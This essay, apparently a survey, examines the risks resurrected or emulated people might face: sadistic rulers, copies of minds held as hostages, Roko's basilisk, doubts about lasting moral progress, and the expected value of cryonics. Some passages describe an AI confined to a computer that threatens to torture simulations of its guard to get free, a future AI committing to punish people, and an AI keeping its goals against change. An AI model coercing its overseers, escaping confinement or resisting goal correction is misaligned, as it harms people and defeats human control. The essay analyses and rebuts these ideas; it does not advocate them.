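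The dictators' cruelty was often more personal. Hitler wanted to see film of the men who had tried to kill him, and film of strangers would presumably have pleased him less. A ruler with resurrection technology could bring back an enemy who had died before the ruler could take revenge, and kill him repeatedly. If the ruler had also uploaded his mind, he might remember his enemies for centuries. A patient who died in 2026 would probably mean nothing to him, unless they belonged to a religion, nation or class that he hated.

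*Sadism and s-risks from first principles* says that the amount of suffering in the future depends partly on the relative power of sadistic preferences. A sadist would cause much less suffering if he couldn't control anyone. Althaus and Baumann therefore favour democracy, the separation of powers and other checks on rulers, and recommend developing tests of malevolence that people cannot cheat. They think screening is especially important for the first people whose brains are uploaded, because those people could greatly influence what follows. But governments might use the tests to brand their opponents as psychopaths, and even honest testers would make mistakes. If 1% of candidates were malevolent and a test gave the right answer 95% of the time, about five in six of the candidates it flagged would be innocent.

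Instructions to destroy a preserved brain could also help. Synaptic gives the example of a malevolent dictator whose army is about to take over. Such instructions could work against a slow conquest, but would fail if power changed hands overnight or a new law forbade the staff to act.

### Copies as hostages

Someone might hurt a resurrected person to put pressure on somebody else. Suppose a criminal steals the brain scan of a woman's dead husband. He demands a million dollars and says that if she refuses, he will run the scan and torture whoever wakes up. She might pay because she believes the copy would be her husband, or because she thinks it would be a new person who loves her and would suffer.

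Copies would make extortion cheap. An ordinary kidnapper has to guard his hostage, risks prison, and loses his leverage if the hostage dies. A criminal with a scan can make as many hostages as he wants and store them as files. A threat is profitable on average if the chance of success times the ransom is greater than the chance of failure times the cost of carrying it out. An ordinary kidnapper who demands $1 million and would spend $200,000 carrying out his threat needs about one victim in six to pay. If torturing a copy costs $100 in computing, about one in 10,000 is enough for the same ransom.

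On the other hand, copies make it harder for the criminal to offer anything in return. The woman cannot know that he has deleted the file, so he could take her money and come back the next year with the same demand. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that a fanatic's threats are more believable than his promises, since people expect him to hurt those he hates but not to keep a bargain with them. Anyone who uses copies for extortion has the same problem, and someone who understood this might see little point in paying. The criminal could also save the $100 by sending her a convincing fake. If she cannot tell a fake from a suffering copy, he has no financial reason to make anyone suffer.

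Resurrected people are useful as hostages only while someone who can meet a threatener's demands cares about them in particular. A man who died recently might have a spouse who would pay a ransom, but a man who died 300 years ago probably has no one left who would. A benevolent government or AI might give up a great deal to prevent anyone from being tortured, but a threatener could then use newly made minds instead. The obvious protections are encrypted scans, heavy penalties for unauthorised copying, and a firm public policy of never giving in to threats. If nobody gave in, threats would gain nothing, although a threatener who did not believe in the policy might still test it.

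In a related case, the person being threatened is also the person who would be tortured. A commenter under *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* describes an AI confined to a computer that asks its guard to let it out. It threatens to create and torture billions of simulations of the guard if the guard refuses, and adds that the guard may already be one of them. A guard who believed this could conclude that they were almost certainly a simulation about to be tortured. But the AI could not make accurate copies without a scan of the guard's brain, and the guard would have no way to check its claim.

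### Roko's basilisk

The best-known threat against reconstructed people comes from a 2010 LessWrong post by a user called Roko. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* explains that Roko was considering a future AI that tried to do what humanity would want on reflection. Roko suggested that such an AI might have committed itself to punish people who had known about threats to human survival and had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. The prospect of punishment would make people give more, so the AI would exist sooner. Most of those people might be dead by then, so the AI would have to reconstruct them to punish them. The argument is named after the basilisk, a mythical reptile that kills with a glance, because merely learning of the argument was supposed to put a person in danger.

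Many later accounts describe Roko's post as an attempt to frighten people into donating. But according to *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk*, Roko was arguing that nobody should build an AI of this kind. Other LessWrong users rejected the reasoning at once. Yudkowsky, who founded the site, deleted the post and banned the subject for several years, which made the post famous.

The main objection is that the AI would gain nothing by carrying out the punishment. By the time it exists, people will have either donated or not, and torturing them cannot change that. The torture would only use up resources that the AI could put toward its goals.

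The reply is that a commitment can be worth making even if keeping it later is a waste. An example on LessWrong involves Alice, who is alive now, and Bob, a program that will run in the future. Bob will do things Alice likes if she leaves it a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she does not. Alice has read Bob's code and is certain that someone will run it, so the threat affects her before Bob exists. But if the code makes Bob check whether punishing her would achieve anything, she can see that it will not punish her, so she can keep her money. The threat works only if Bob will punish her even when doing so no longer achieves anything.

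Whether a rational agent would do so depends on a disputed question in decision theory. Under causal decision theory, the standard view, an agent considers only what its action will cause, so Bob would leave Alice alone. Yudkowsky had proposed an alternative, partly to explain how two rational agents could cooperate when each can predict the other. Under his theory, Bob can consider that Alice's choice depends on an accurate prediction of Bob's choice. The reasoning that allows cooperation seems to allow blackmail too.

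Yudkowsky still thinks the threat fails. Alice knows Bob's code exactly, but nobody alive knows nearly as much about a future superintelligence. An AI would also do best if people believed the threat and it then didn't carry it out, so they would need very strong evidence that it was not bluffing. And Alice can adopt a policy of ignoring all blackmail while accepting fair trades, which leaves Bob with no reason to threaten her. Yudkowsky adds that an AI that tortured people would not be acting on humanity's considered values. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* argues that the usual reasons for dismissing this kind of extortion are inconclusive. But showing that the danger is real requires explaining how a person could know enough about an AI that does not exist to be threatened by it. Without that explanation, the basilisk is a poor reason to fear resurrection.

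A living ruler would not have this problem. He could announce that he will resurrect and torture anyone who dies fighting him, and his opponents would hear the threat and know who made it. He would also have a reason to carry it out. Reviving a dead rebel and torturing her in public could not change what she had done, but it could deter others from joining the next rebellion. A substitute would not serve this purpose, because people must believe that the victim is the rebel herself. Althaus and Baumann cite studies linking dark traits to a greater readiness to use threats, so the rulers most likely to think of this may also be more willing to do it.

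Rebels could arrange for their comrades to burn their bodies and destroy their records, and foreign governments could refuse to hand over scans. Apart from these measures, the dead would depend on the same limits on power that protect the living. A ruler who had defeated all his opponents would have nobody left to deter, so he would keep torturing a resurrected rebel only if he hated her or enjoyed it.

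## Whether moral progress can be relied on to continue

The moral maturation thesis combines three claims: that morals have improved over history, that the causes of this improvement will still operate when people can resurrect the dead, and that the improvement will extend to the people they resurrect. Someone could think the abolition of slavery was real progress and still doubt that anybody in the year 3000 will care what happens to a mind stored on a disk. If each claim had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all three are true would be about 51%. If one of the claims were false, the dead would not necessarily suffer, since even a civilisation no better than ours might treat them decently or leave them alone.

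Optimists and pessimists about resurrection disagree mainly about whether moral progress will last and whom it will reach. Those who think reasoning drives moral progress expect it to continue as people learn more. Others think it depends on prosperity or self-interest, so they expect it to last only as long as those conditions do, and to do little for people who have nothing to offer.

### Reasoning and the widening of concern

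In *The Expanding Circle*, the philosopher Peter Singer (1981) compares reasoning to an escalator. A person who steps on meaning to go a few metres may find it hard to get off before the end. In Singer's account, ethics began when people living in groups had to justify their conduct to one another. A man who takes more than his share of the food cannot defend himself by saying that it benefits him, because his neighbours could all say the same. He needs a reason they could accept, which requires him to treat his own interests as no more important than theirs.

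Singer then applies the same test to whole societies. If "it benefits me" is a bad justification, "it benefits my society" is no better to anyone outside that society. Accepting one but rejecting the other is inconsistent, and Singer thinks people who reason will not tolerate this inconsistency forever. Moral concern should keep widening until it includes every being that can feel pleasure or pain. It would therefore include a resurrected person who could suffer, whether in a body or on a computer.

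History offers some support for expecting moral progress to continue. Singer quotes a Greek tombstone from the fifth century BC in praise of a man who had killed seven others in battle and yet "brought sorrow to no one". Plato thought Greeks should stop enslaving other Greeks but could go on enslaving foreigners. The French state used to confiscate the property of foreigners who died in France. The revolutionary assembly ended this in 1790 in the name of human brotherhood. Napoleon's legal code then limited the reform to foreigners whose own countries treated French citizens the same way, and France dropped that condition in 1819. This last change is encouraging for the dead because it removed a requirement of reciprocity, which they may be unable to meet.

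However, people who exclude outsiders usually give some further reason, such as that the outsiders are dangerous or stupid, or that they do not feel pain as we do. Reasoning widens concern only when somebody notices that such beliefs are false. A researcher who believed that emulations feel nothing could accept Singer's principle and still run agonising experiments on them. People can also accept a moral conclusion without acting on it. Singer wrote in 1981 that moral thinkers were only beginning to accept equal concern for all humans, and that it was still far from accepted in practice.

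The philosopher Michael Huemer argues in *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism* that the widening has gone much further than people tend to notice, and that moral truth explains it. Huemer is a moral realist, which means he thinks some moral claims are true whatever anyone believes. By liberalism he means a broad outlook that treats people as moral equals, respects the dignity of individuals and opposes needless violence and coercion. The murder rate in Europe fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3 today. Every country has outlawed slavery, most of them within the past two centuries. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half were by the time Huemer wrote.

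Huemer thinks that rival explanations for the spread of liberal values fail. Biological evolution is too slow, since segregation in the United States lost its respectability within a single lifetime. Appealing to culture does not explain why so many cultures changed in the same direction. Explaining each reform separately, for example by saying that slavery became less profitable as countries industrialised, would make it a coincidence that torture, conquest and the exclusion of women from voting all lost support in the same period. Huemer concludes that liberal values spread because they are correct and people gradually discover this, much as astronomers in Japan, Egypt and Venezuela have come to agree about the age of the Earth.

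In Huemer's account, a few people in each generation notice some of their society's mistakes, and no one has to see the whole truth. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but did not extend this to atheists. Once people had accepted the toleration Locke wanted, others could argue for extending it. Huemer expects reformers to be more rational than their opponents on average and to hold more influential positions, so their changes should accumulate over centuries.

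If Huemer is right, any civilisation that keeps arguing about ethics should keep improving, and one that can resurrect the dead will probably have been arguing for a long time. But other philosophers explain the same history without appealing to moral truth, citing trade, technology and the need to cooperate in larger societies. Nathan Cofnas attributes the convergence to self-interest. Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, argues that this explanation has a gap, so the dispute is not settled. It matters a great deal for the dead because employers and governments had something to gain from granting rights to people who could strike, vote, fight or buy things, and a mind on somebody else's computer can do none of these unless its owner allows it.

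The trend is also less steady than it looked. Huemer thought democracy appeared ready to take over the world. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that rates political systems, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024, the first time in over twenty years that autocracies had been in the majority. A decade or two of decline does not disprove a trend that has lasted for centuries, but a bad century could still ruin the lives of people revived during it.

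### Concern as a luxury

In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell suggest that human morality responds to conditions, much as the bodies of some species of water flea do. These fleas grow spines and a helmet if they detect chemicals from predators while they are developing, but not in safe water, because the armour slows them down and takes energy to grow. On their account, people who see signs that outsiders might attack them, compete with them for food or infect them tend to develop an exclusive morality, which limits concern to their own group. In safer conditions, their concern can extend to more people. Buchanan and Powell therefore call inclusive morality a luxury good, which is likely to be widespread and stable only where people have escaped the hardships of early human life.

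This explains why progress came late and how it can reverse. If hardship returns, or enough people believe that it has, concern will tend to shrink again. False alarms are likely because humans evolved in conditions where trusting a dangerous stranger could be fatal, while avoiding a harmless one meant losing a chance to trade. If the fatal mistake was a hundred times as bad, it made sense to avoid any stranger who had more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous, even though nearly all of them were harmless.

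Politicians can take advantage of this. Buchanan and Powell describe a manual in Nazi Germany that instructed teachers to teach children the Golden Rule, but to make clear that it applied only to racial comrades. Nazi propaganda compared Jews to bacteria and plague-carrying rats, and propaganda before the Rwandan genocide called Tutsis cockroaches. Buchanan and Powell point out that such language is itself a sign of moral progress, because nobody would need to persuade people that the victims were less than human if most people did not already think that human beings deserve consideration.

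On this account, a civilisation able to resurrect people has a good chance of being kind, since it would probably be rich, healthy and safe from most natural dangers. This may be the best argument for the moral maturation thesis, because it gives a reason why technology and concern for others should increase together.

But safety makes good relations with outsiders possible without guaranteeing them. Buchanan and Powell think that even in peaceful conditions, early humans probably dealt with other groups out of strategic self-interest. Revived people would have little to offer a civilisation with the same motive. They would also be easy to present as a threat, for instance as carriers of extinct prejudices, and easy to dehumanise as mere recordings. A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews considers moral improvement undeniable but notes that Buchanan and Powell are cautious about claiming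 a net advance.

A revived person might also need good conditions to last for a very long time. If a severe moral collapse had a 1% chance of happening in any century, someone who lived for 10,000 years would have about a 63% chance of living through at least one. The collapse might not affect them, and they might by then be able to defend themselves, but being treated well when they were revived would not protect them.

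### Whether intelligence brings good values

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. This orthogonality thesis opposes the view of some optimists that resurrectors will be kind because they will be much cleverer than we are. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. An AI could use that skill to count the grains of sand on a Philippine island, and becoming cleverer would only make it better at counting.

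The thesis can hold even if moral truths exist and anyone who fully understood them would want to act on them. Bostrom argues that an agent could be superb at planning and still lack whatever ability is needed to understand these truths. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning. A resurrector who cared about all suffering except that of emulations could be equally competent.

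Bostrom also gives a reason why an AI might resist moral progress. An AI that wants to make paperclips will make fewer if it later comes to want something else, so it has a reason to keep its present goals. He allows for exceptions, such as an AI that wants to become more compassionate. Without a wish like that, an AI that started out indifferent to human suffering could remain indifferent however long it thought.

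The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not how common they will be. Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version, that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist. We can't use either version to estimate how likely the resurrectors are to be cruel. Bostrom thinks we can sometimes predict an AI's goals from what its designers wanted, and that an emulation of a human might keep human motives, although the copying could corrupt them. If the resurrectors are our descendants or emulations of them, human history is a better guide to their behaviour than the range of all possible minds.

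### How much future people would need to agree on

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that even in fairly good conditions, most people with power in the future are unlikely to both discover the correct moral view and want to act on it. People now agree about the value of health and wealth partly because these are useful for almost any purpose, and partly because people have done little moral reflection so far. Their views may move far apart as they reflect more.

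Moorhouse and MacAskill regard past moral progress as weak evidence that it will continue. Modern values shaped our own, so we would probably think values had improved whichever way they had changed. The changes may also have had causes that will not last. Perhaps liberal values helped industrial economies to grow, an advantage those values could lose once AI does most of the work. Or perhaps countries adopted similar values to make trade easier and war less likely. Pressure of this kind can change sincere beliefs. The Mormon church gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

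Their most worrying point for the dead is that many groups won better treatment by demanding it. Women, workers and colonised peoples organised, protested and went on strike. Chickens cannot do this, and neither could digital minds designed never to complain. A resurrected human could complain, but others would hear the complaint only if the resurrector allowed it.

Superintelligent advisers might help, but people may not want their advice. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask for help achieving their own aims. Greater wealth might also make people more generous, since someone who already has everything they want loses little by helping others. But Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their fortunes and give away around $50 billion, or 6% of that.

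These arguments are about whether the future will achieve most of the value it could have, which is a very demanding standard. Agreeing not to torture people requires much less moral agreement. A utilitarian, a Catholic and a Buddhist would design different utopias, but all of them could support a ban on painful experiments. So if moral views fail to converge, as Forethought predicts, that would not by itself put resurrected people in much danger.

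Even a minority that cared about the dead could protect some of them by trading with everyone else. Suppose a laboratory would earn $1,000 from a painful experiment on an emulation and $900 from a painless one. If people who cared paid it $150 to choose the painless experiment, the laboratory would be $50 better off. Such trades work best when the other side is indifferent to the suffering and preventing it costs little. A sadist would ask for much more, and an extortionist might threaten to hurt emulations precisely because others would pay to prevent it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think such threats could destroy much of the value that trade creates.

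### Mistakes that nobody has noticed

A society can also do terrible things while believing it is behaving well. Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, argues that ours is probably doing so, because almost every earlier society had serious moral blind spots and ours is unlikely to be the first to get everything right. The Romans, for example, considered themselves civilised because they had abolished human sacrifice, but they kept slaves and crucified people.

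Williams adds that we might be wrong about many moral questions, including who matters morally, what harms them, how to punish, and what we owe to strangers and future people. If we were 95% confident of being right on each of 15 independent questions, we should be only about 46% confident of being right on all of them. A wiser society that was 99% confident on each would still have about a 14% chance of being badly wrong somewhere. Most of those mistakes would not involve the dead, but some would.

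Williams gives an example of how a mistake could go unnoticed. Each half of a human brain might have its own consciousness, and one might spend its life taking orders from the other. If so, the United States contains some 300 million slaves whom nobody has tried to help. Williams does not claim this is likely. But a civilisation that ran detailed models of people could easily overlook a conscious mind inside one of them.

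A society can also err in opposite directions. One that cared too little about revived people might experiment on them, while one that put too much value on keeping them alive might forbid them to die. Williams recommends treating moral inquiry as urgent and staying flexible enough to change course quickly. A civilisation that followed this advice would still make mistakes, but it might notice sooner that it was harming people.

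### Prisoners and the abolition of torture

The treatment of people who cannot resist or leave, such as prisoners under interrogation, is better evidence of how a future civilisation would treat resurrected humans than the treatment of citizens in general. Medieval courts in much of Europe tortured suspects as a normal part of legal procedure. Huemer describes how interrogators tortured suspected witches until they confessed and named others, whom the authorities could then torture too.

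Frederick the Great restricted judicial torture in Prussia in 1740 and abolished it there in 1754, and most of Europe followed within about a century. Enlightenment writers such as Cesare Beccaria attacked torture as cruel and unreliable. But the legal historian John Langbein argues that courts already had less need for it. They had once required either two eyewitnesses or a confession to convict someone of a serious crime, but judges had since become able to send people to prison or the galleys on weaker evidence. If Langbein is right, the moral case against torture succeeded partly because governments no longer had to give up much to accept it.

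Huemer writes that torture has disappeared from Europe and most of the world over the past four hundred years. This is much truer of the law than of what governments do. A 1984 United Nations convention forbids torture in all circumstances, including war, and more than 170 countries have joined it. In 2014 Amnesty International said it had reported torture or other ill-treatment in 141 countries over the previous five years.

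The United States had joined the convention before the attacks of September 2001. After the attacks, government lawyers defined torture so narrowly that the CIA could waterboard prisoners, making them feel that they were drowning. The CIA did this to one man 183 times in one month, and held its prisoners at secret sites abroad where no court could easily reach them. President Obama ended the programme in 2009, and Congress later restricted the methods that interrogators could use.

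This history suggests that a rich democracy can return to torture within months when it feels threatened, as Buchanan and Powell would expect. The ban still had some effect, because the government had to hide the torture and call it something else, and journalists, lawyers and officials eventually exposed it. A secret prison for emulations could be much harder to find, because it would need no guards and could fit inside an ordinary data centre.

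### From atrocities to consent

Medical research shows a similar mixture of reform and long delay. In Nazi concentration camps, doctors put prisoners in freezing water, starved them of oxygen and infected them with diseases, often until they died. Many of the doctors wanted useful results, such as better ways of treating pilots who had fallen into the sea. In 1947, American judges at Nuremberg convicted 16 of the 23 doctors and officials on trial. Their judgment included ten principles for research, now known as the Nuremberg Code, the first of which requires the subject's voluntary consent.

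In 1931 Germany's interior ministry issued guidelines that required consent for experiments on humans. In 1933 the Nazi government passed a strict animal protection law that restricted experiments on animals. So a society can have good rules, and even extend its concern to new kinds of being, while completely excluding some humans.

The Nuremberg Code did not stop American researchers from mistreating people. In 1932 the US Public Health Service began to study untreated syphilis in several hundred Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. The researchers told the men they were being treated for "bad blood". When penicillin became the standard treatment in the 1940s, the researchers withheld it. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the service, objected in the 1960s, but a panel of doctors decided in 1969 to continue. The study ended in 1972 after Buxtun gave the story to a journalist. Two years later,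 Congress passed a law that led to independent review of research and stronger rules on consent.

These rules protect people far better than the men at Tuskegee were protected, and they have lasted for half a century. But the study continued for 25 years after the Nuremberg Code. A mind running at 1,000 times normal speed would live through 25,000 years in that time. The reform also depended on an insider willing to speak out and a public that recognised the victims as people. A revived person might have an insider's help but not the public's, if most people thought emulations were only software.

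### Animals in laboratories and on farms

Researchers don't need an animal's consent to experiment on it. In Great Britain, the Home Office counted about 2.6 million scientific procedures on living animals in 2024, down from more than 4 million in 2015. The European Union and Norway used a little over 8 million animals in 2022. The United States has no comparable total because its Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice bred for research, which make up most laboratory mammals.

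Governments have recently tried to reduce these numbers. In April 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration announced a plan to phase out animal tests for some drugs, including antibody treatments. In November 2025 the British government published a strategy for replacing animals in science, with a target of cutting certain drug studies on dogs and non-human primates by at least 35% by 2030.

Both governments expect computer models, human cells and other new methods to replace much of today's animal testing. These policies came partly from concern for animals and partly from evidence that animal tests often predict human reactions badly. This suggests that good substitutes and moral concern might work together to protect resurrected people, but it is less reassuring about research that has no substitute. European Union law forbids animal experiments that cause severe and lasting suffering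 which nobody can relieve, yet it lets governments permit them for exceptional scientific reasons. The researchers in Story's Valuable Specimen case would probably apply for similar permission.

Farming is a much larger exception to moral progress. People slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, according to figures from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that over 70 billion come from factory farms, and note that factory farming did not exist in 1900. The world now produces roughly five times as much meat as in 1961, while its population has grown less than threefold.

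Concern for animals has clearly grown since the nineteenth century, but the number of animals living in misery has grown much faster. There have been some reforms, such as the European Union's 2012 ban on the barest cages for hens and California's ban on the sale of eggs and pork from the most tightly confined animals. But the European Commission promised in 2021 to propose a wider ban on cages by the end of 2023, and missed that deadline.

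A defender of the moral maturation thesis can reply that most people think animals matter less than humans, and that resurrected humans would be human. This is a fair reply if the resurrectors still think of themselves as human. If they have changed as much as some futurists expect, they might feel as different from us as we feel from pigs. The farming figures also show what can happen when hurting a being is profitable, the victims are out of sight and the harm is easy to repeat, all of which could be true of copied minds.

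### Minds whose feelings are in doubt

Even humans have suffered because others doubted they could feel. Into the 1980s, surgeons often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthetic, because they feared the drugs might kill the babies and many believed newborns did not feel pain as adults do. Other drugs paralysed the babies, so they could not struggle. Practice changed after trials in the 1980s showed that babies did better with proper pain relief. Many emulations might lack the loving parents and well-meaning doctors that these babies had.

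People sometimes act on behalf of beings whose sentience is in doubt. In 2022 Britain legally recognised octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient after a scientific review, although the law did not stop cooks from boiling lobsters alive. Work on digital minds has begun unusually early, whereas factory farming was already an enormous industry before the welfare of its animals attracted much research. *Digital Minds in 2025* reports that a group coordinated by Longview Philanthropy issued the first large call for funding proposals devoted to AI consciousness and moral status.

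Surveys give a rough idea of what the public now thinks about sentient AI. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports the answers of 1,099 US adults in late 2024. Asked whether AI could ever be sentient, 35% said yes, 25% said no and 40% were not sure. About 17% thought sentient AI already existed. Among those with an opinion, 66% supported a ban on developing it, up from 58% in 2021.

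People might support a ban on sentient AI out of compassion for the new minds or fear of them, and these motives would have very different effects once such minds existed. Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, found that 38% of Americans supported legal rights for sentient AI, so many people would apparently rather prevent such minds than protect them. The results also varied with the sample. When Pauketat and colleagues put the same questions to 1,510 people from an online recruitment service, only 57% supported the ban, and this group showed less moral concern for AI despite having more experience of using it.

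Experts and the public also seem to disagree sharply about whether digital consciousness is possible. In PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, the researcher Lucius Caviola says only about 23% of ordinary people think AI could be conscious in principle. The experts in *Futures with Digital Minds* considered it very likely. Their median forecast was that 50% of citizens would eventually want digital minds to have basic protection from harm, though individual forecasts varied widely. They thought people might become more sympathetic after talking to such minds, and that a richer society could better afford to protect them.

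Support from half the public might be enough to pass a law, but many people would still see nothing wrong with breaking it. Resurrected humans would have some advantages over other digital minds. They would have names, life stories and perhaps living descendants, and someone revived in a body would look like anyone else. An emulation could describe its pain in ordinary language, but language models can do this too, and people who have learned to ignore such statements from software might also ignore them from resurrected humans.

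## Whether the risk of suffering makes being resurrected a bad bet

Someone deciding whether to sign up for preservation cannot know who will control the revival. Unless there is an afterlife, burial or cremation will bring them no further experience. Preservation might have the same result, or it might bring a second life that they are glad to have or one that they find unbearable. Many advocates of cryonics have left out the last possibility, which makes the choice look easy.

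### The argument that the preserved have nothing to lose

Robert Ettinger gave the original version of the argument when he proposed cryonics in *The Prospect of Immortality* (1964). If revival never works, frozen people stay dead, as they would have in the grave. If it does work, they live again, which Ettinger thought so valuable that "even slender odds would be worth embracing". In game theory, preservation would be called a weakly dominant strategy, meaning it never turns out worse than the alternative and sometimes turns out better, so a person could choose it without estimating any odds.

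Ettinger wrote that people who disliked the future could destroy themselves or "climb back into the freezer". According to Story, major cryonics organisations still promote Ettinger's book, and the anthropologist Tiffany Romain found the argument circulating widely among cryonicists in a form Romain calls the "why not?" approach.

In *Cryoethics* (2009), the bioethicist David Shaw compares choosing cryonics to Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that people should bet on God's existence because they stand to gain everything if they are right and lose nothing if they are wrong. In Shaw's version, the prize is revival instead of heaven, and the stake is $80,000 instead of a life of religious observance. That was what Alcor's cheaper form of preservation cost at minimum at the time. Shaw calls the possible benefits "virtually infinite" and says a person who loses the bet will never be able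 to regret it. He also thinks the cryonic version avoids the usual objections to Pascal, because it doesn't require people to make themselves believe anything or pick one god out of many.

Shaw gives one religious reason why preservation could leave a person worse off. If God exists, the dead person's soul might reach the gates of heaven and find them shut when the body goes into liquid nitrogen. Shaw would happily take that risk. Shaw also worries that a future government might refuse to revive anybody, but does not discuss one that would revive people and then mistreat them. To the objection that endless life would be boring, Shaw replies that even immortals could kill themselves.

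In *The case for cryonics*, Moen (2015) makes the more modest claim that cryonics has a small but non-negligible chance of being technically feasible, and that even a small chance can make it a rational choice when the alternative is certain death. BioEdge, a bioethics news site, similarly describes ordinary cryonics as a gamble between zero quality-adjusted life years (years of life weighted by how good they are) and a potential gain. But health economists sometimes give negative weights to conditions that people consider worse than death, and a revived person could spend many years in such a condition.

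*The Pascal's Wager of Cryopreservation* (Gibson, 2022) quotes the Cryonics Institute as offering its customers "an ambulance ride to the high-tech hospital of the future". Unlike most ambulance patients today, a cryonics patient doesn't know which laws the hospital will have to obey, or whether they will be able to discharge themselves if they dislike the treatment.

### Story's Trap Objection

Someone in a trap situation cannot end a life that will never again be worth living. Story gives as examples prisoners whose captors are slowly torturing them to death, and many people with both late-stage Alzheimer's disease and untreatable depression. Ettinger and Shaw both rely on suicide as a way out, so their replies fail in these cases.

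The Trap Objection is that preservation might lead to a trap situation, while cremation cannot. If a trap is possible, however unlikely, preservation could turn out worse than cremation, so it is not a weakly dominant strategy.

Story's main example is a person whose mind a company uploads to a virtual world running at 10,000 times normal speed, where they must endure 500,000 years of tedium. Story considers this a real possibility because many respectable views in the philosophy of mind allow for uploading, and because companies already run virtual worlds that some people find unbearably tedious. Another example is painful research on a revived person, as in Valuable Specimen.

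The objection also requires that some lives are worse than death. Story points out that all the major views about why death is bad allow this. Followers of Epicurus can accept it even more easily, because they think death isn't bad for the person who dies. Story adds that people can lose the bet even if they are able to end their lives. Suicide is hard to carry out, so a revived person might be deeply miserable for centuries and still be unwilling to do it.

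Signing up for cryonics could still be reasonable despite the risk of suffering, just as driving to work is usually reasonable despite its risks. Story accepts that cryonics might be a good risky bet, and takes no position on whether a person can be justified in choosing it. But advocates who defend it as a risky bet have to argue that traps are unlikely compared with good outcomes.

Two years earlier, Story had drawn a stronger conclusion, comparing preservation to a bet with unknown chances of winning or losing unknown amounts and suggesting that refusing it is "arguably the safer and better option". Refusing is certainly safer, but it is harder to see why it would be better, since someone who knows nothing about the odds or the stakes has no more reason to expect a loss than a gain. Only an unusually cautious person should refuse on those grounds, and the 2024 paper says only that cryonics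 may not appeal to highly risk-averse people.

Story's paper also makes a separate objection, based on the philosopher L. A. Paul's work on transformative experiences. Such experiences teach people something they could not have known beforehand and change what they care about, as having a first child often does. Waking up in the distant future would probably be one. Somebody from 400 BCE could not confidently judge whether life in the United States today would be good for them, even if it would be very good, and people alive now are in a similar position regarding the year 2500. This makes it hard to judge how good or bad revival would be. But people can reasonably choose preservation because they want to find out what the future is like, which ethnographic studies suggest is a common motive among cryonicists.

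### A worked sum

Story gives no probabilities, so the figures here are invented, but they make it easier to see what the decision depends on. Let no revival be worth 0, and let a good revived life of 1,000 years be worth +1. If a year of misery is as bad as a good year is good, and all years count equally, 500,000 years in the virtual world are worth −500. Suppose that a preserved person has a 5% chance of the good life and a 0.05% chance of the trap, and otherwise never wakes. The expected value of preservation, ignoring its price, is then

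0.05 × 1 + 0.0005 × (−500) = 0.05 − 0.25 = −0.20.

On these figures preservation is a bad bet, even though the good life is a hundred times as likely as the trap. The person would break even if the trap were worth −100 (100,000 years of misery) instead of −500, or if its probability were 0.01% instead of 0.05%.

The answer is very sensitive to the example's details. In Story's 2022 version, the virtual world runs at only 1,000 times normal speed, so the victim endures 50,000 years. That makes the trap worth −50 and the expected value +0.025, which is a good bet, but a fast enough virtual world would make it a bad one.

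| Assumption changed | Value of the good life | Value of the trap | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | −500 | −0.20 |
| The trap lasts 50,000 years | +1 | −50 | +0.025 |
| A year of misery is ten times as bad as a good year is good | +1 | −5,000 | −2.45 |
| The good life also lasts 500,000 years | +500 | −500 | +24.75 |
| Each later year counts 0.1% less than the one before | +1 | −1.58 | +0.049 |
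| No life can be worse than −10 | +1 | −10 | +0.045 |
| Chances below 0.1% count as zero | +1 | ignored | +0.05 |

The original calculation puts the trap on a fast computer but leaves the good life at ordinary speed. This is unfair to the optimistic case, because a civilisation that could give an unhappy person 500,000 years could presumably do the same for a happy one. If both lives are equally long and intense, only their probabilities matter, and the odds of 100 to 1 make preservation an excellent bet. Shaw's "virtually infinite" benefits would strengthen the case further. But if a good life could last forever, a trap might too, and comparing a chance of infinite happiness with a chance of infinite misery gives no answer.

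Discounting also helps the optimist's case. In the fifth row, the person gives each year after revival slightly less weight than the year before. At 0.1% a year, 500,000 years of misery count as about 1,000 full-weight years, compared with about 630 for the good life. Even a rate of just over 0.001% would make the expected value positive. But discounting is hard to justify, because a year of agony ten thousand years after revival would feel as bad as one in the first year, yet at 0.1% it would count for less than a 20,000th as much.

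A person's memories and aims might change so much over ten thousand years that the sufferer would hardly be the same person. Someone who thinks this can reasonably discount that suffering when deciding what is good for themselves. But somebody would still suffer, and the person who signed up to be resurrected would have helped to bring it about.

Some people think that value is bounded, so twice as many years of misery are not always twice as bad. If no life can be worse than −10, the trap lowers the expected value only a little, and any limit less severe than −100 leaves it positive. But near such a limit, further suffering makes a life almost no worse. This implies that a victim who had already endured 400,000 years would have very little reason to want to avoid the next 100,000, which is hard to believe.

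### Whether tiny chances count

Another way to defend the bet is to ignore very small probabilities. In *Can we decrease the risk of worse-than-death outcomes following brain preservation?*, one participant put the chance of torture after revival at "the noise level", along with fairy tales coming true. The participant refused to give a number because doing so would mean giving in to Pascal's mugging, a thought experiment in which a stranger demands money and threatens harm so great that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify paying.

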